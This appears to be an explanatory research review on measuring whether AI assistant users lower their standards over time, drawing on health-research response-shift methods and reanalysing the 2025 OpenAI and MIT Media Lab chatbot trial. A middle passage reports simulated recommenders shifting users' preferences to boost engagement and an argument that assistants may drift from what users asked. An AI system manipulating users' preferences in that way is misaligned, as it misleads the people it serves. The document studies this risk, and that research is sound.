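# Long randomized trials of AI assistant use and the outcomes that would reveal lowered user standards

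## What a lowered standard is, and why satisfaction alone cannot show it

Developers and researchers often judge an AI assistant by asking its users how satisfied they are. Over weeks of use, those ratings can rise because the assistant helps or because users have come to expect less of it. A user's standard, or acceptance threshold, is the lowest quality, as the user judges it, that they will accept in an answer. A lowered standard is a fall in this threshold that neither better answers nor a better understanding of the task can explain.

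Imagine a bookkeeper who starts using an assistant to draft client letters and summarize tax rules. After each session she rates her satisfaction with it from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. Her ratings average 3 in the first week and 4 two months later. The company behind the assistant may have improved it. She may have learned to phrase her requests better, or started giving it easier work. She may also have stopped reading the tax summaries closely, or got used to letters she would once have rewritten. Her ratings would look the same in every case.

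Ratings in real studies are also ambiguous. In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 19 people an emotional-support companion called PAIR for 14 days. Helpfulness ratings rose while people's messages became shorter. PAIR remembered earlier conversations, so people may have had less to explain. They may also have been putting in less effort, and the ratings fit both explanations. Practice can also affect ratings. In *Not Just Novelty* (2024), a study of 12 people using an AI workflow, participants reported that they fully understood it after an average of 4.27 sessions, or about 1.4 hours of use, and this familiarity changed how useful they found it. One participant still did not fully understand it after ten sessions.

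### What a randomized trial can settle

In a randomized trial, researchers assign people to groups, called arms, by chance, treat the arms differently and then compare them. Because assignment is random, the arms start out alike on average in everything from age to patience, so a difference at the end that is too large to be chance must come from the treatment. The outcome measure is what the researchers record to compare the arms, such as a rating, a test score or the number of sources a person opened.

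The comparison matters even in short studies. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek advice from a language model every day for five days, and compared an ordinary version with two personalized ones. Several of the changes over time came mainly from repeated exposure, not from personalization. If the researchers had tested only the personalized versions, they could easily have attributed those changes to personalization.

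Trials of AI also need a frozen model, a version that does not change during the study, because companies often update the model behind a product name. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) count two kinds of model as frozen: dated versions that vendors publish as fixed, such as gpt-4-0314, and models whose files are public in a single release. They add that a company can still run a fixed version with new background instructions or a new limit on answer length. Even with a frozen model, users may get better answers in week eight by asking better questions.

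Suppose a trial does all this well. Half of a thousand bookkeepers use a frozen assistant every day, the other half use it once a week, and the daily group ends up one point more satisfied. Daily use caused the extra point, but randomization can't show whether the daily users got better letters or judged them less strictly, because daily use can affect both.

### A simple model of a verdict

In Chen and colleagues' model, a user accepts an answer when the quality they perceive, *q*, reaches a threshold, *r*. (The model was built for a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and reject both when even the better one falls short of *r*.) Reported satisfaction then behaves roughly like *q* − *r*, the amount by which perceived quality exceeds or falls short of the threshold.

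Perceived quality depends on the answer, the task and how closely the user looks. It can therefore differ from audited quality, the score the answer gets from independent judges or tests, with the user's rating and trial arm hidden. The table illustrates the bookkeeper's two months with invented numbers. Quality is on a ten-point scale, and her rating equals 4 plus the margin.

| Situation | Audited quality | Perceived quality *q* | Threshold *r* | Rating |
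|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Week 8, better answers | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Week 8, lower threshold | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Week 8, less scrutiny | 6 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Week 8, better answers and a higher threshold | 8 | 8 | 9 | 3 |

Only the better answers are a real benefit, meaning an improvement on a measure that does not depend on the user's current standard. If her threshold falls, she sees the same flaws but no longer minds them. If she scrutinizes answers less, she is as demanding as ever but misses a flaw worth one point. The change in satisfaction equals the change in audited quality, plus the change in the flaws she overlooks, minus the change in her threshold, *r*. Only the change in satisfaction is observed, and it is not enough to determine the other three.

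Both the answers and her threshold could also have changed. If the answers got worse by one point and her threshold fell by two, her rating would still climb from 3 to 4. Yao (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human–LLM Interaction*, similarly argues that an assistant can feel more helpful and more familiar while its answers drift away from what the user asked. The paper bases this on an invented scenario and has no data.

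The last row of the table shows the reverse error. The answers have improved by two points, her threshold has risen by two, and her rating has not changed. A company looking only at satisfaction would conclude that its improvements had achieved nothing. This could happen in practice, since Chen and colleagues found that visitors to the comparison site Chatbot Arena grew harsher toward unchanged models. They add that votes cannot distinguish a higher threshold from closer scrutiny. Likewise, when satisfaction rises, ratings cannot distinguish a lower threshold from less careful scrutiny.

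The subtraction is a simplification, because some experiences please people even when they are only average. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic Adaptation*, suggest adding a constant to account for this. An assistant's warm manner, for example, might raise its satisfaction rating by about a point regardless of *q* and *r*.

### Where theory expects the threshold to go

Expectation-confirmation theory, which comes from marketing, is one of two older theories that describe how people's reference points move. Richard Oliver proposed it in *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980) and tested it in a two-stage field study of flu inoculation. In his account, a customer forms an expectation, compares the product with it, and is pleased or disappointed depending on the gap. A fairly poor product can therefore satisfy people who expected little.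 The Newcastle University review *Expectation Confirmation Theory* gives the example of early versions of Windows, which many people found very useful despite stability problems because they had no settled idea of how stable such software should be.

Oliver's theory assumes the user's expectation is set before use. In later work, the expectation can change with experience of the product. If so, the bookkeeper's expectation should drift toward the quality this particular assistant has been delivering.

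Adaptation-level theory is the work of the psychologist Harry Helson, who gave it book-length treatment in 1964. It began as an explanation of color vision and spread from there to behavioral psychology and economics, a history that Edwards (2018), in *Harry Helson’s Adaptation-Level Theory, Happiness Treadmills, and Behavioral Economics*, traces. Helson proposed that people judge any stimulus against the average of the stimuli they have met before, which he called the adaptation level. Frederick and Loewenstein give a widely used later form that puts more weight on recent experience:

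AL(t) = a · X(t − 1) + (1 − a) · AL(t − 1)

Here X is the level a person experiences, AL is the adaptation level, and *a*, between 0 and 1, sets the speed of adjustment. The felt response depends on X minus AL. In the bookkeeper's case, *r* stands in for AL, each step is one week, and *a* is 0.5, the value Frederick and Loewenstein use in their illustration. Her answers stay at 6. Over the first four weeks, her threshold falls from 7 to 6.5, 6.25 and 6.125, while her rating rises from 3 to 3.5, 3.75 and 3.875. By week eight the rating is within a hundredth of 4, although the answers have not improved. If her threshold starts at 5 instead, her rating falls from 5 toward 4.

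Both theories thus imply that thresholds fall among people who expected more than the product delivered and rise among those who expected less, which is a good reason for a trial to record expectations before the first session. The theories differ on which experiences count. If a colleague shows the bookkeeper a stronger assistant, adaptation-level theory predicts a higher threshold for her own, because her reference point combines her experiences of all assistants. Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman looked for this kind of contrast in *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978) by comparing 22 major lottery winners with 22 other people. The winners were no happier, and ordinary events pleased them less.

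Both theories need some care when applied to thresholds, because what a person expects can differ from what they require. The bookkeeper may fully expect an error in a tax summary and still refuse to pass it on to a client. Expectations can also affect perceived quality. The Newcastle review notes that when a technology is hard to evaluate, users may rely more on what they expected of it than on how it performed. A high expectation could therefore raise *q* as well as *r*.

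Frederick and Loewenstein also distinguish a shifted reference point from desensitization. In their example, a prisoner in a seven-foot cell is at first so miserable that a nine-foot cell seems hardly better. Once his reference point shifts, he suffers less and cares more about those two feet. If he is desensitized instead, he suffers less because all differences feel smaller to him. The distinction matters for measurement because a user whose threshold has merely shifted should still notice which of two answers is worse, while a desensitized user might not.

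### Preferences that are easy to satisfy

Part of the worry about lowered standards comes from research on recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos, posts or products to show people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, argue that training a system to maximize long-run engagement creates an incentive to change what users want. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, for instance because more content matches them, so users who acquire those preferences will engage more. In their simulation, a recommender trained by trial and error for long-run engagement pushed users' tastes toward a single point, and one that optimized only for the immediate response did so less. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) offers a formal test for such exploitation, which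 checks whether the same training would have produced different recommendations if recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

These users were simulated, and Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence occurs in practice. The analogy to assistants is reasonable because developers train them on human judgments of answers, but training on judgments of single answers rewards long-run changes in the user far less directly than training on months of engagement would. Some evidence also suggests that users' preferences are stable. In September 2025, *PRISM-X* (2026) resurveyed people who had described in 2023 how they wanted AI to behave. Daily use in the group had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, yet 92.0% agreed that their old description still reflected their preferences. This is better evidence about what people want from AI than about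 how much of it they insist on, since a person can go on wanting accuracy while accepting less of it.

### When accepting less is reasonable

A user's threshold can fall for good reasons. In her first week, the bookkeeper may have wanted letters she could send without reading them. Few human assistants would meet that demand, and after a month she accepts drafts that need two minutes of editing. Her threshold has fallen because she understands the task better, so this does not count as a lowered standard. Frederick and Loewenstein argue more generally that such adjustment can help people, because an unpleasant state that persists is probably one they cannot change, and getting used to it frees their effort for things they can.

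"Good enough" is harder to judge. Suppose she now tolerates a stiff tone in appointment reminders, because polishing them takes time and no client minds. She also tolerates tax summaries that leave out an exception, because checking them takes time too. Her threshold may have dropped by the same amount for both, but only the missing exception can cost a client money. The harm comes from errors that reach people who rely on the work, and her rating does not measure those errors. A trial therefore has to include tasks where mistakes have consequences, and count the mistakes that get through.

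Chen and colleagues similarly allow for rising standards. If users' needs have really grown, a current measure of satisfaction should reflect that growth, and they recommend reporting this measure next to one with a fixed standard.

### Three outcomes that could separate the explanations

In ordinary use, the answers, how carefully users check them, and the threshold for accepting them can all change at the same time. Each candidate outcome for a trial holds some of these fixed.

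To test discrimination, the ability to tell good answers from bad ones, researchers give every participant the same saved answers, some with planted errors. Because the answers stay the same, improvements in the assistant cannot explain any change in the verdicts. Signal detection theory, a method from the study of perception, separates discrimination from the criterion, the point at which a person switches from rejecting to accepting. The bookkeeper's criterion has moved if she still sees that the flawed summary is worse but now accepts it, whereas she has lost discrimination if she can no longer tell it from the sound one.

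Verification effort is what a user does to check an answer before relying on it, such as opening a source, re-running a calculation or editing. Measurements of it are comparable only if the tasks and their stakes stay fixed, because people sensibly check an appointment reminder less than a tax return. Even then, less checking does not prove a lowered standard, because a user who has learned where the assistant tends to go wrong may check half as often and catch just as many errors.

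The remaining candidate compares satisfaction with audited quality, using the same judges or tests to score the answers from week one and week eight. If her satisfaction rises while the audited score stays flat, better answers cannot be the reason. The remaining explanations are overlooked flaws, a lower threshold or a liking for the assistant's manner. To tell which applies, the researchers would still need the planted errors and a log of what she checked.

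## How health research separates changed standards from changed health

Health researchers have faced the same problem for decades. Patients with a life-threatening disease often report a stable quality of life, even when their health is getting worse by clinical measures. They may have found good ways to live with the illness, or they may be rating their lives against a lower standard. Researchers use the term "response shift" for a change in what a person's self-rating means. Some of their methods for detecting it would also work in trials of AI assistants, though most have serious weaknesses.

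### From training courses to quality of life

The idea began in research on organizations. In 1976 Robert Golembiewski and colleagues divided changes in self-reports into three types. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, 2021) lists the original definitions alongside later ones. Suppose the employees of an office rate its teamwork 4 one year and 5 the next. In alpha change, teamwork has improved and the employees' scale has stayed the same. In beta change, their scale has moved. For example, they might give ordinary cooperation a higher mark after a miserable project with another office. In gamma change, their idea of teamwork has changed, perhaps because they now see open disagreement as part of it. Golembiewski argued in 1979 that researchers must rule out gamma change and control for beta change before they can interpret a difference in scores as alpha change.

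The term "response shift" dates from the same year, when George Howard and colleagues were evaluating training courses. After a course meant to make people less dogmatic, many participants rated themselves more dogmatic than before, although they and their therapists thought the course had helped. Howard argued that the course had taught them to recognize dogmatism, so their first ratings had been too low. Similarly, a user who learns to spot invented sources may rate the same AI assistant lower while getting more out of it.

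In 1999 Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz brought the idea into research on health-related quality of life. They defined response shift as a change in the meaning of a person's self-evaluation, and named three causes:

- **Recalibration** is a change in internal standards. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* repeats the example of a person who rates chronic pain at 7 out of 10, suffers a kidney stone, and then rates the same chronic pain at 5. The bookkeeper might recalibrate after a week with a much worse assistant, and give a 5 to letters she used to give a 4.
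- **Reprioritization** is a change in how much each aspect counts. At first the bookkeeper judges the assistant mainly on accuracy. In tax season she cares most about speed, and her overall rating rises because the assistant has always been fast.
- **Reconceptualization** is a change in what the person takes the question to be about. In week one she understands "helpful" to mean that the assistant produces a finished letter. By week eight she means that it gives her something to start from.

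Recalibration corresponds to beta change, while reprioritization and reconceptualization are two kinds of gamma change. Recalibration is the closest to a lowered standard, but reprioritization can also produce one if users come to give accuracy less weight.

Frans Oort put the definition into mathematical form in 2005. Let X be the rating, A the true level of whatever it is supposed to measure, and V the time of measurement. Ratings are comparable over time if

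f(X | A = a, V = v) = f(X | A = a)

for all values of a and v. In words, people at the same true level give the same spread of ratings whenever researchers ask them. Oort noted that a violation of this rule could have other causes, such as a change in response habits, so a narrower definition would count only violations that come from the three causes above. In practice the difficulty is that nobody can observe A. Engineers calibrate an instrument against a standard of known accuracy, but self-reports have no such standard, according to *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, because each respondent is their own.

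### The then-test

Howard's team also devised the then-test, still the best-known detection method. Participants rate themselves at the start (the pretest) and again at the end (the posttest). Immediately after the posttest, they rate their starting point again, using their current standards. In *Is there a response shift in generic health-related quality of life*, a study of brain tumor patients six months after surgery, a research nurse told patients to judge their earlier state afresh rather than remember and copy their old answers.

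The then-test score minus the pretest score gives the recalibration. The posttest score minus the then-test score gives the adjusted change. This change should be free of recalibration because the participant made both ratings on the same day, presumably with the same standard.

In *How peoples’ ratings of dental implant treatment change over time?*, 98 patients filled in a questionnaire about how their mouth and teeth affected their lives, on which lower scores are better. They averaged 36.4 before treatment and 12.7 afterward. Looking back, they rated their condition before treatment at an average of 32.4.

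| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Observed change | 12.7 − 36.4 | −23.7 |
| Recalibration | 32.4 − 36.4 | −4.0 |
| Adjusted change | 12.7 − 32.4 | −19.7 |

The two parts add up to the observed change, so on this reading about a sixth of the apparent improvement came from recalibration. The share was larger among the 14 patients with overdentures (removable dentures held by implants), at 11.6 of 38.2 points, than among the 72 patients with implant-supported crowns, at 2.7 of 21.2 points. The overdenture group improved by 17.0 points more than the crown group in the raw scores, and by 8.1 points more after adjustment for recalibration.

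Shifts in participants' standards can bias randomized trials too if they differ between groups. Sawatzky, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *Implications of response shift for micro-, meso-, and macro-level healthcare decision-making*, warn that such shifts can hide a real difference between arms or create a false one. Randomization does not prevent this, because the treatments can change participants' standards differently in each arm after the trial starts.

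The most common objection to the then-test is that people misremember. Blome and Augustin (2016), in *Measuring change in subjective well-being*, point out that a gap between pretest and then-test could mean that the patient's scale has moved, that the patient misremembers the starting point, or both. Researchers cannot tell which from the test alone. Many who used it nevertheless attributed the whole gap to recalibration, while others attributed it all to faulty memory.

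Researchers have tried several ways to remove memory error from the gap. One is to add a recall test, which asks patients what answer they gave at the start. Researchers treat the error in that recollection as pure memory error and subtract it from the gap. Blome and Augustin doubt that this works, because a patient who has forgotten the answer may reconstruct it from a memory of how they felt, using today's scale. Schwartz and colleagues used a question of fact instead. They asked patients with multiple sclerosis whether they had been using walking aids, treated errors on that question as memory error, and subtracted the same share from the gaps for subjective experiences such as fatigue. This method assumes that people remember fatigue as accurately as they remember using a walking aid.

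Howard's original design partly controls for memory errors. He counted a response shift only if the gap between pretest and then-test was larger in the trained group than in a control group, so errors common to both groups cancel out. They do not cancel if the treatment changes how people remember, which is quite possible when only one group has taken a memorable course.

Other evidence against the then-test concerns the questionnaires themselves. Sandra Nolte and colleagues reported in 2009 that then-test answers failed a statistical check of whether they measured the same thing as the ordinary ones. In a later randomized study, they found that including then-test questions altered people's posttest answers. Schwartz and Sprangers (2010), in *Guidelines for improving the stringency of response shift research using the thentest*, responded to such problems with a checklist for better studies.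 By 2022 Schwartz had abandoned the method. *Listening to the elephant in the room* (Schwartz, Huang and colleagues, 2022) calls it "obsolete" and excludes studies that relied on it. Some researchers still defend it because they have no better method. In *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, a study of knee surgery, they accept that the gap mixes recalibration with memory error, and count only gaps of at least 10 points on a 100-point scale.

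The then-test can also mislead when an assistant's users read its work less closely. Suppose the bookkeeper's rating has risen from 3 to 4. If her threshold has fallen by a point, she will re-rate the first week at 4, and the then-test will correctly show that the whole rise is recalibration. But if her threshold is unchanged and she now misses a flaw because she has stopped reading closely, she may still remember the flaws in the early letters and re-rate that week at 3. The then-test would show a full point of adjusted improvement, although the letters are no better.

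### Checking whether a questionnaire still measures the same thing

A different approach needs no extra questions, only a questionnaire with several items. Researchers use structural equation models, which treat the answers to the items as signs of something they cannot observe directly, such as overall satisfaction. For each item the model has the form

x = τ + λF + ε

where x is the answer, F is overall satisfaction, λ (the loading) is how strongly the item reflects F, τ (the intercept) is the item's level when F is zero, and ε is what remains. The researchers fit the model to both waves of data and test whether τ, λ and the variance of ε can be the same in each. If they can, the questionnaire has measurement invariance, and a change in F is comparable over time. If not, the researchers find the parameters that moved, let them differ between waves, and estimate the change in F again.

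*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) explains that in Oort's version, each kind of shift appears as a different statistical change. A changed intercept indicates that people have recalibrated by the same amount all along the scale, and a changed residual variance indicates that they have stretched or shrunk the scale. A changed loading indicates reprioritization. If an item's loading is zero in one wave but not in the other, people have either added that item to their idea of satisfaction or dropped it.

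Adjusting for response shift can make little difference to the results. *Response shift after coronary revascularization* followed patients after treatment to restore blood flow to the heart. The adjustment raised the estimated effect size for improvement in physical health from 0.83 to 0.87, and in mental health from 0.45 to 0.47.

A failed invariance test does not prove that anyone's standards have changed. Blome and Augustin describe a treatment that improves only what a single item measures. The item then rises without a matching rise in the overall factor, just as it would if patients had recalibrated their answers to it. If the bookkeeper learns to ask for a friendlier tone, her rating of tone will rise faster than her other ratings, and the invariance test may wrongly indicate a response shift.

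The opposite error matters more in a trial of assistants, where researchers would most want to find a general decline in standards. The model detects recalibration by comparing items with one another. If the bookkeeper becomes less demanding about everything at once, all her answers rise together, and the model counts the rise as an increase in satisfaction.

### Asking everyone to rate the same cases

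Anchoring vignettes are short descriptions of cases, usually hypothetical, that participants rate several times. Because the descriptions stay the same, a change in a rating must come from the participant.

Ida Korfage and colleagues used vignettes with prostate cancer patients in 2007. As Blome and Augustin describe the study, each vignette described a health state, including any urinary, bowel and erectile problems, and patients rated it from 0 ("very bad") to 10 ("very good"). The researchers interpreted changes in these ratings mainly as reprioritization, meaning that patients had come to care more or less about particular problems. Blome and Augustin add that patients' sense of what "very bad" means may also have changed, so vignettes can show that a shift occurred without showing which kind.

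Researchers can also use vignettes to correct self-ratings. If a patient's rating of her own health rises by 1 point while her ratings of the same vignettes rise by 0.6, then 0.6 of the rise may come from a change in how she rates, which leaves 0.4 for better health. The subtraction works only if she applies the same standard to the vignettes as to herself. This is a demanding assumption, because a patient may judge a stranger described on paper quite differently from herself. Sébille, Lix and colleagues (2021) list it among the method's assumptions in *Critical examination of current response shift methods*. They compared 11 methods and concluded that none is best overall.

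### How large the shifts are

In *Do internal standards of quality of life change in lung cancer patients?*, Broberger, Sprangers and Tishelman (2006) used the then-test with patients who had inoperable lung cancer. Patients rated their fatigue, physical function and overall quality of life soon after diagnosis. Up to 115 of them repeated the ratings at three months and up to 89 at six months, each time also rating their starting point in retrospect. The researchers also asked patients whether they felt they had become worse, stayed the same or improved, and expected standards for fatigue and overall quality of life to shift only among those who had noticed a change.

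The results did not fit that pattern. For fatigue, the researchers found significant shifts among patients who had become worse at three months and those who had improved at six months, but not among those who had improved at three months or become worse at six. For overall quality of life, they found shifts among patients who had improved and, at three months, among those who reported no change, but none among those who had become worse. They declined to conclude that internal standards had changed. One possible explanation is that these patients, who were already severely ill at the first measurement, had adapted to their symptoms before the study began.

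A meta-analysis from the same year pooled effect sizes from 19 studies, mostly based on the then-test. The average shift, ignoring direction, ranged from 0.08 for pain to 0.32 for fatigue, which Sawatzky and colleagues (2021) describe as generally small. Shifts went in both directions and largely canceled out. For overall quality of life, the average was 0.30 when direction was ignored and 0.02 when it was counted. The researchers reached no definite conclusion about whether such shifts matter clinically.

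*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Verdam and colleagues, 2024) analyzed a much larger literature of 171 studies and estimated that a test for response shift finds one about 20% of the time. The figure was 30% for the then-test and 14% for structural equation models and related methods. The choice of method explained more of the variation than any other factor examined. Ahmed and colleagues had reported in 2005 that the two methods disagreed, with the then-test finding a shift and a structural equation model finding none.

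The average effect size in the 2024 analysis was 0.30, and it was already 0.27 in studies lasting less than a month, which is encouraging for anyone planning a trial of several weeks. These averages probably overstate the typical shift. The researchers averaged the sizes of the shifts, ignoring their direction, so random error alone would produce a result above zero. Most of the effects also came from the then-test, so they include memory error. Where they could, the researchers divided by the standard deviation of individual changes, so the 0.30 can't be read directly as a difference between two trial arms.

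In randomized trials, response shift has more often hidden benefits than created apparent ones. Schwartz and colleagues judged that 10 of the 17 papers in their review had enough statistical power to detect a large effect. Seven of those 10 reported that the treatment looked better after adjustment for response shift, and none reported that it looked worse. Patients whose health improves may come to expect more of it. However, the seven papers covered only six trials, and 12 of the 17 papers were secondary analyses, so researchers could have selectively reported adjustments that favored the treatment. Even so, a trial of AI assistants should be able to detect both rising and falling standards.

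### Measurement error or real adaptation?

Researchers disagree about what a response shift is. Ubel, Peeters and Smith (2010), in *Abandoning the language of "response shift"*, objected that the term combines scale recalibration, which is a source of measurement error, with causes of real change in quality of life, such as adaptation. A patient who recalibrates picks a different number despite feeling the same as before, while a patient who adapts feels better. They proposed replacing "response shift" with the narrower terms "scale recalibration" and "adaptation".

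Distinguishing changed standards from changed health can affect how a result is interpreted. *Anticipated adaptation or scale recalibration?* cites patients who were recovering from surgery but reported no improvement in their quality of life. Their quality of life may not have improved, or it may have improved while they raised the standard they judged it by.

Reeve (2010), in *An opportunity to refine our understanding of “response shift”*, preferred to refine the term and saw no advantage in giving it up, since it was well known and had changed how researchers measure quality of life over time. Ubel and Smith's (2010) rejoinder, *Why should changing the bathwater have to harm the baby?*, noted how much the two sides agreed on. Sprangers and Schwartz themselves had conceded that the words do not capture what they are supposed to describe. The term has survived, but Ubel's distinction has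 proved useful. Blome and Augustin, for example, treat only recalibration as an error when the aim is to measure how people feel, because someone who feels good as a result of changed priorities does still feel good.

That reasoning only partly applies to assistants. Medical treatment aims partly at a patient's peace of mind, and palliative care researchers have described adaptation as a desirable outcome. If the bookkeeper comes to accept tax summaries that leave out exceptions, her adaptation may be just as real, but she has still lowered her standards, and her clients don't benefit. A trial therefore has to distinguish between better answers, a user who has come to accept worse ones, and a user who has only changed what she means by a rating of 5.

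### What trials of assistants can borrow

Of the methods used in health research, vignettes carry over best to trials of AI assistants. Instead of vignettes, every participant rates a set of saved answers, whose quality has been audited, before the first session and at every later wave. This avoids much of the trouble vignettes have in health research. Participants rate real answers to the kind of task they do every day, so their ratings should match how they judge answers in their own work more closely than patients' ratings of a stranger match their ratings of themselves. The judges' scores also provide the external standard that quality-of-life research lacks.

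If ratings of the saved answers rise more among heavy users than among light users, researchers still need to find out whether the heavy users' standards have changed or only how they use the rating scale. They can also ask for a decision with a fixed meaning, such as whether the participant would send the letter to a client as it stands. A user who has only changed how they use the scale should still make the same decisions. Participants may remember answers they have seen before, so the researchers would need several sets of answers of equal audited quality, given in random order across the waves.

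The then-test is worth keeping only in a modified form. A patient has to rely on memory to judge the week of her diagnosis, but the bookkeeper can reread the letters from her first week because the assistant's logs contain them. Researchers could mix these with recent letters, remove the dates, and ask her to rate them all in one sitting. This would also fix the problem with careless reading, since she would overlook the same flaws in old and new letters. If she rates the two batches equally, and rates the old letters higher than she did in week one, her satisfaction has probably risen for reasons other than better letters.

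Structural equation models can serve as a supplementary check in a large trial whose questionnaire has several items. Schwartz and colleagues use a rule of thumb of 200 people per group at each time point. An easier addition is to measure directly how people arrive at their ratings, as Rapkin and Schwartz (2004) propose in *Toward a theoretical model of quality-of-life appraisal*. A trial could ask users what they were comparing the assistant with when they chose a number, such as a human colleague, another assistant, or the same assistant a month earlier.

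The lung cancer study also suggests whom to recruit. People who have used assistants every day for two years may have already done most of their adjusting, so a trial that enrolled only them could find little change in their standards. Researchers should record earlier use and include enough newcomers to analyze separately.

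## The OpenAI and MIT Media Lab trial of 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for 28 days. The researchers were studying loneliness and dependence, not users' standards. But they collected more than 300,000 messages and asked participants about satisfaction and trust, so their data could contain some evidence about standards.

### Conditions and outcomes

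Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned participants to nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking to ChatGPT with three kinds of conversation, all using GPT-4o. Participants typed, spoke with a voice version that had a neutral, professional manner, or spoke with one that had a more expressive, "engaging" manner. In the open-ended conditions, they could talk about anything. In the personal conditions, they received a daily prompt about something like what they were grateful for, and in the non-personal conditions, about something like how historical events had shaped modern technology. The researchers asked everyone to use the chatbot for at least five minutes a day.

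MIT Media Lab describes the trial as preregistered, meaning the researchers filed their questions before they had the results. They asked whether the way participants talked with the assistant and the kind of conversation they had would affect four self-reported outcomes.

| Outcome | Questionnaire | Answer scale | First measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | UCLA Loneliness Scale, 8 items | 1 to 4 | Before use |
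| Socialization with real people | Lubben Social Network Scale, 6 items | 0 to 5 | Before use |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | Affective Dependence Scale, 9 items | 1 to 5 | After a week of use |
| Problematic use of the chatbot | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, 11 items | 1 to 5 | After a week of use |

A higher score means more of the outcome, so a high score is good for socialization and bad for the other three. Participants don't judge ChatGPT's answers in any of the questionnaires. Someone can depend heavily on ChatGPT and still be very demanding about what it writes, so a rise in dependence would not show that anyone's acceptance threshold had fallen.

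Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.32 minutes a day, little more than the researchers asked. Individual averages ranged from about 1 minute to about 28. Over four weeks, the average participant used it for about two and a half hours. That is longer than people needed on average to understand the workflow in *Not Just Novelty*, so most participants probably had time to get past the initial confusion. They had much less time to form habits than the bookkeeper, who might use her assistant that long in a single day.

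The stakes were also low. A participant who discusses the history of technology for five minutes because a study asked for it has little reason to reject a vague or slightly wrong answer, whereas the bookkeeper has a client who will act on what she sends. If people in the trial had accepted weak answers by the fourth week, that might have reflected the task more than their standards.

Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 (39%) finished the trial and entered the analysis. Dropout can look like a fall in standards. Suppose half of a group have a threshold of 5, the other half have a threshold of 7, and the chatbot's answers have a quality of 6. If everyone with the higher threshold quits, the average threshold among those who remain is 5, one point below the original average, even though no one's threshold has changed. Dropout can also undo the benefit of random assignment if different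 kinds of people leave different conditions. For example, people who dislike small talk might quit the engaging voice condition but stay in the text condition.

### The results in the March 2025 version

In their main regressions, Fang and colleagues predicted each person's score in week 4 from the person's initial score, assigned condition and usage. In simplified form, the model is

Y₄ = b₀ + b₁Y₀ + b₂M + b₃C + b₄U + e

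where Y₄ is the final score, Y₀ the initial score, M the way of talking, C the kind of conversation, U the average number of minutes per day, and e whatever remains. The researchers assigned M and C, so b₂ and b₃ can estimate causal effects. Participants chose U, so b₄ is only an association.

Participants were on average less lonely at the end of the trial than at the start. Initial loneliness predicted final loneliness with a coefficient of 0.877, so a person who began one point lonelier than someone else would finish about 0.88 points lonelier, other things being equal. Most differences in loneliness between participants therefore existed before the trial began.

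Fang and colleagues reported that the voice versions initially seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and dependence. The advantage shrank among people who used the chatbot more, especially with the neutral voice. People who had personal conversations were slightly lonelier but less emotionally dependent than those who had open-ended ones. Non-personal conversations were associated with more dependence among heavy users. In every condition, people who spent more time with the chatbot tended to be lonelier, more dependent and more prone to problematic use, and to socialize less.

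The findings about heavy users rest on interaction terms, which multiply usage by condition in the regression to estimate how much the slope for usage differs between two conditions. The largest interaction between usage and conversation type had a coefficient of only 0.05. It showed that socialization fell less steeply with usage in the non-personal conditions than in the open-ended ones.

### The later version

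The main result is different in a later abstract. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* that they detected no significant effects of the assigned conditions. The number of participants and the four outcomes are the same. People who chose to use the chatbot more still had consistently worse outcomes, whatever their condition. The subtitle no longer includes the word "randomized", although the abstract still describes a randomized experiment.

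The abstract gives no reason for the change, but a discrepancy in the March version could explain it. One regression table lists 981 observations and 4,896 residual degrees of freedom. Residual degrees of freedom are the number of rows of data minus the number of estimated coefficients, so with one row per person they must be below 981. A model with nine coefficients fitted to 4,905 rows would have 4,896, and 4,905 is 981 people times five weeks.

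Each person has one final score. If that score entered the regression five times, 981 people were counted as 4,905. The coefficients would stay the same, but their standard errors, which measure their uncertainty, would be too small by a factor of about √5, or 2.24. Suppose an effect was reported as 2.5 standard errors from zero. If there were no true effect, chance would produce a result at least that large about 1% of the time. After correction, the effect would be 1.1 standard errors from zero, and that probability would be about 26%. An effect in the March table would need to be about 4.4 standard errors from zero to remain significant at the 5% level.

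The March version also included a mixed model, a type of regression that accounts for which measurements come from the same person, and it showed no effects of the conditions. The later abstract matches that result. The repeated rows are therefore a plausible explanation, but Fang and colleagues do not confirm it in the abstract.

OpenAI wrote in its summary of the research that both model and user behaviors can influence social and emotional outcomes. The revised result gives little support to the claim about model behavior, at least for the versions of ChatGPT in this trial. Fang and colleagues found that both the chatbot and the participants behaved differently across conditions, but detected no difference in the four outcomes. A small effect could still exist, since an average of only 109 people finished in each condition.

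### Why the usage result is not causal

Random assignment made the nine groups alike on average, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the required five minutes. Heavy users may therefore have differed from light users in ways that also affected their loneliness.

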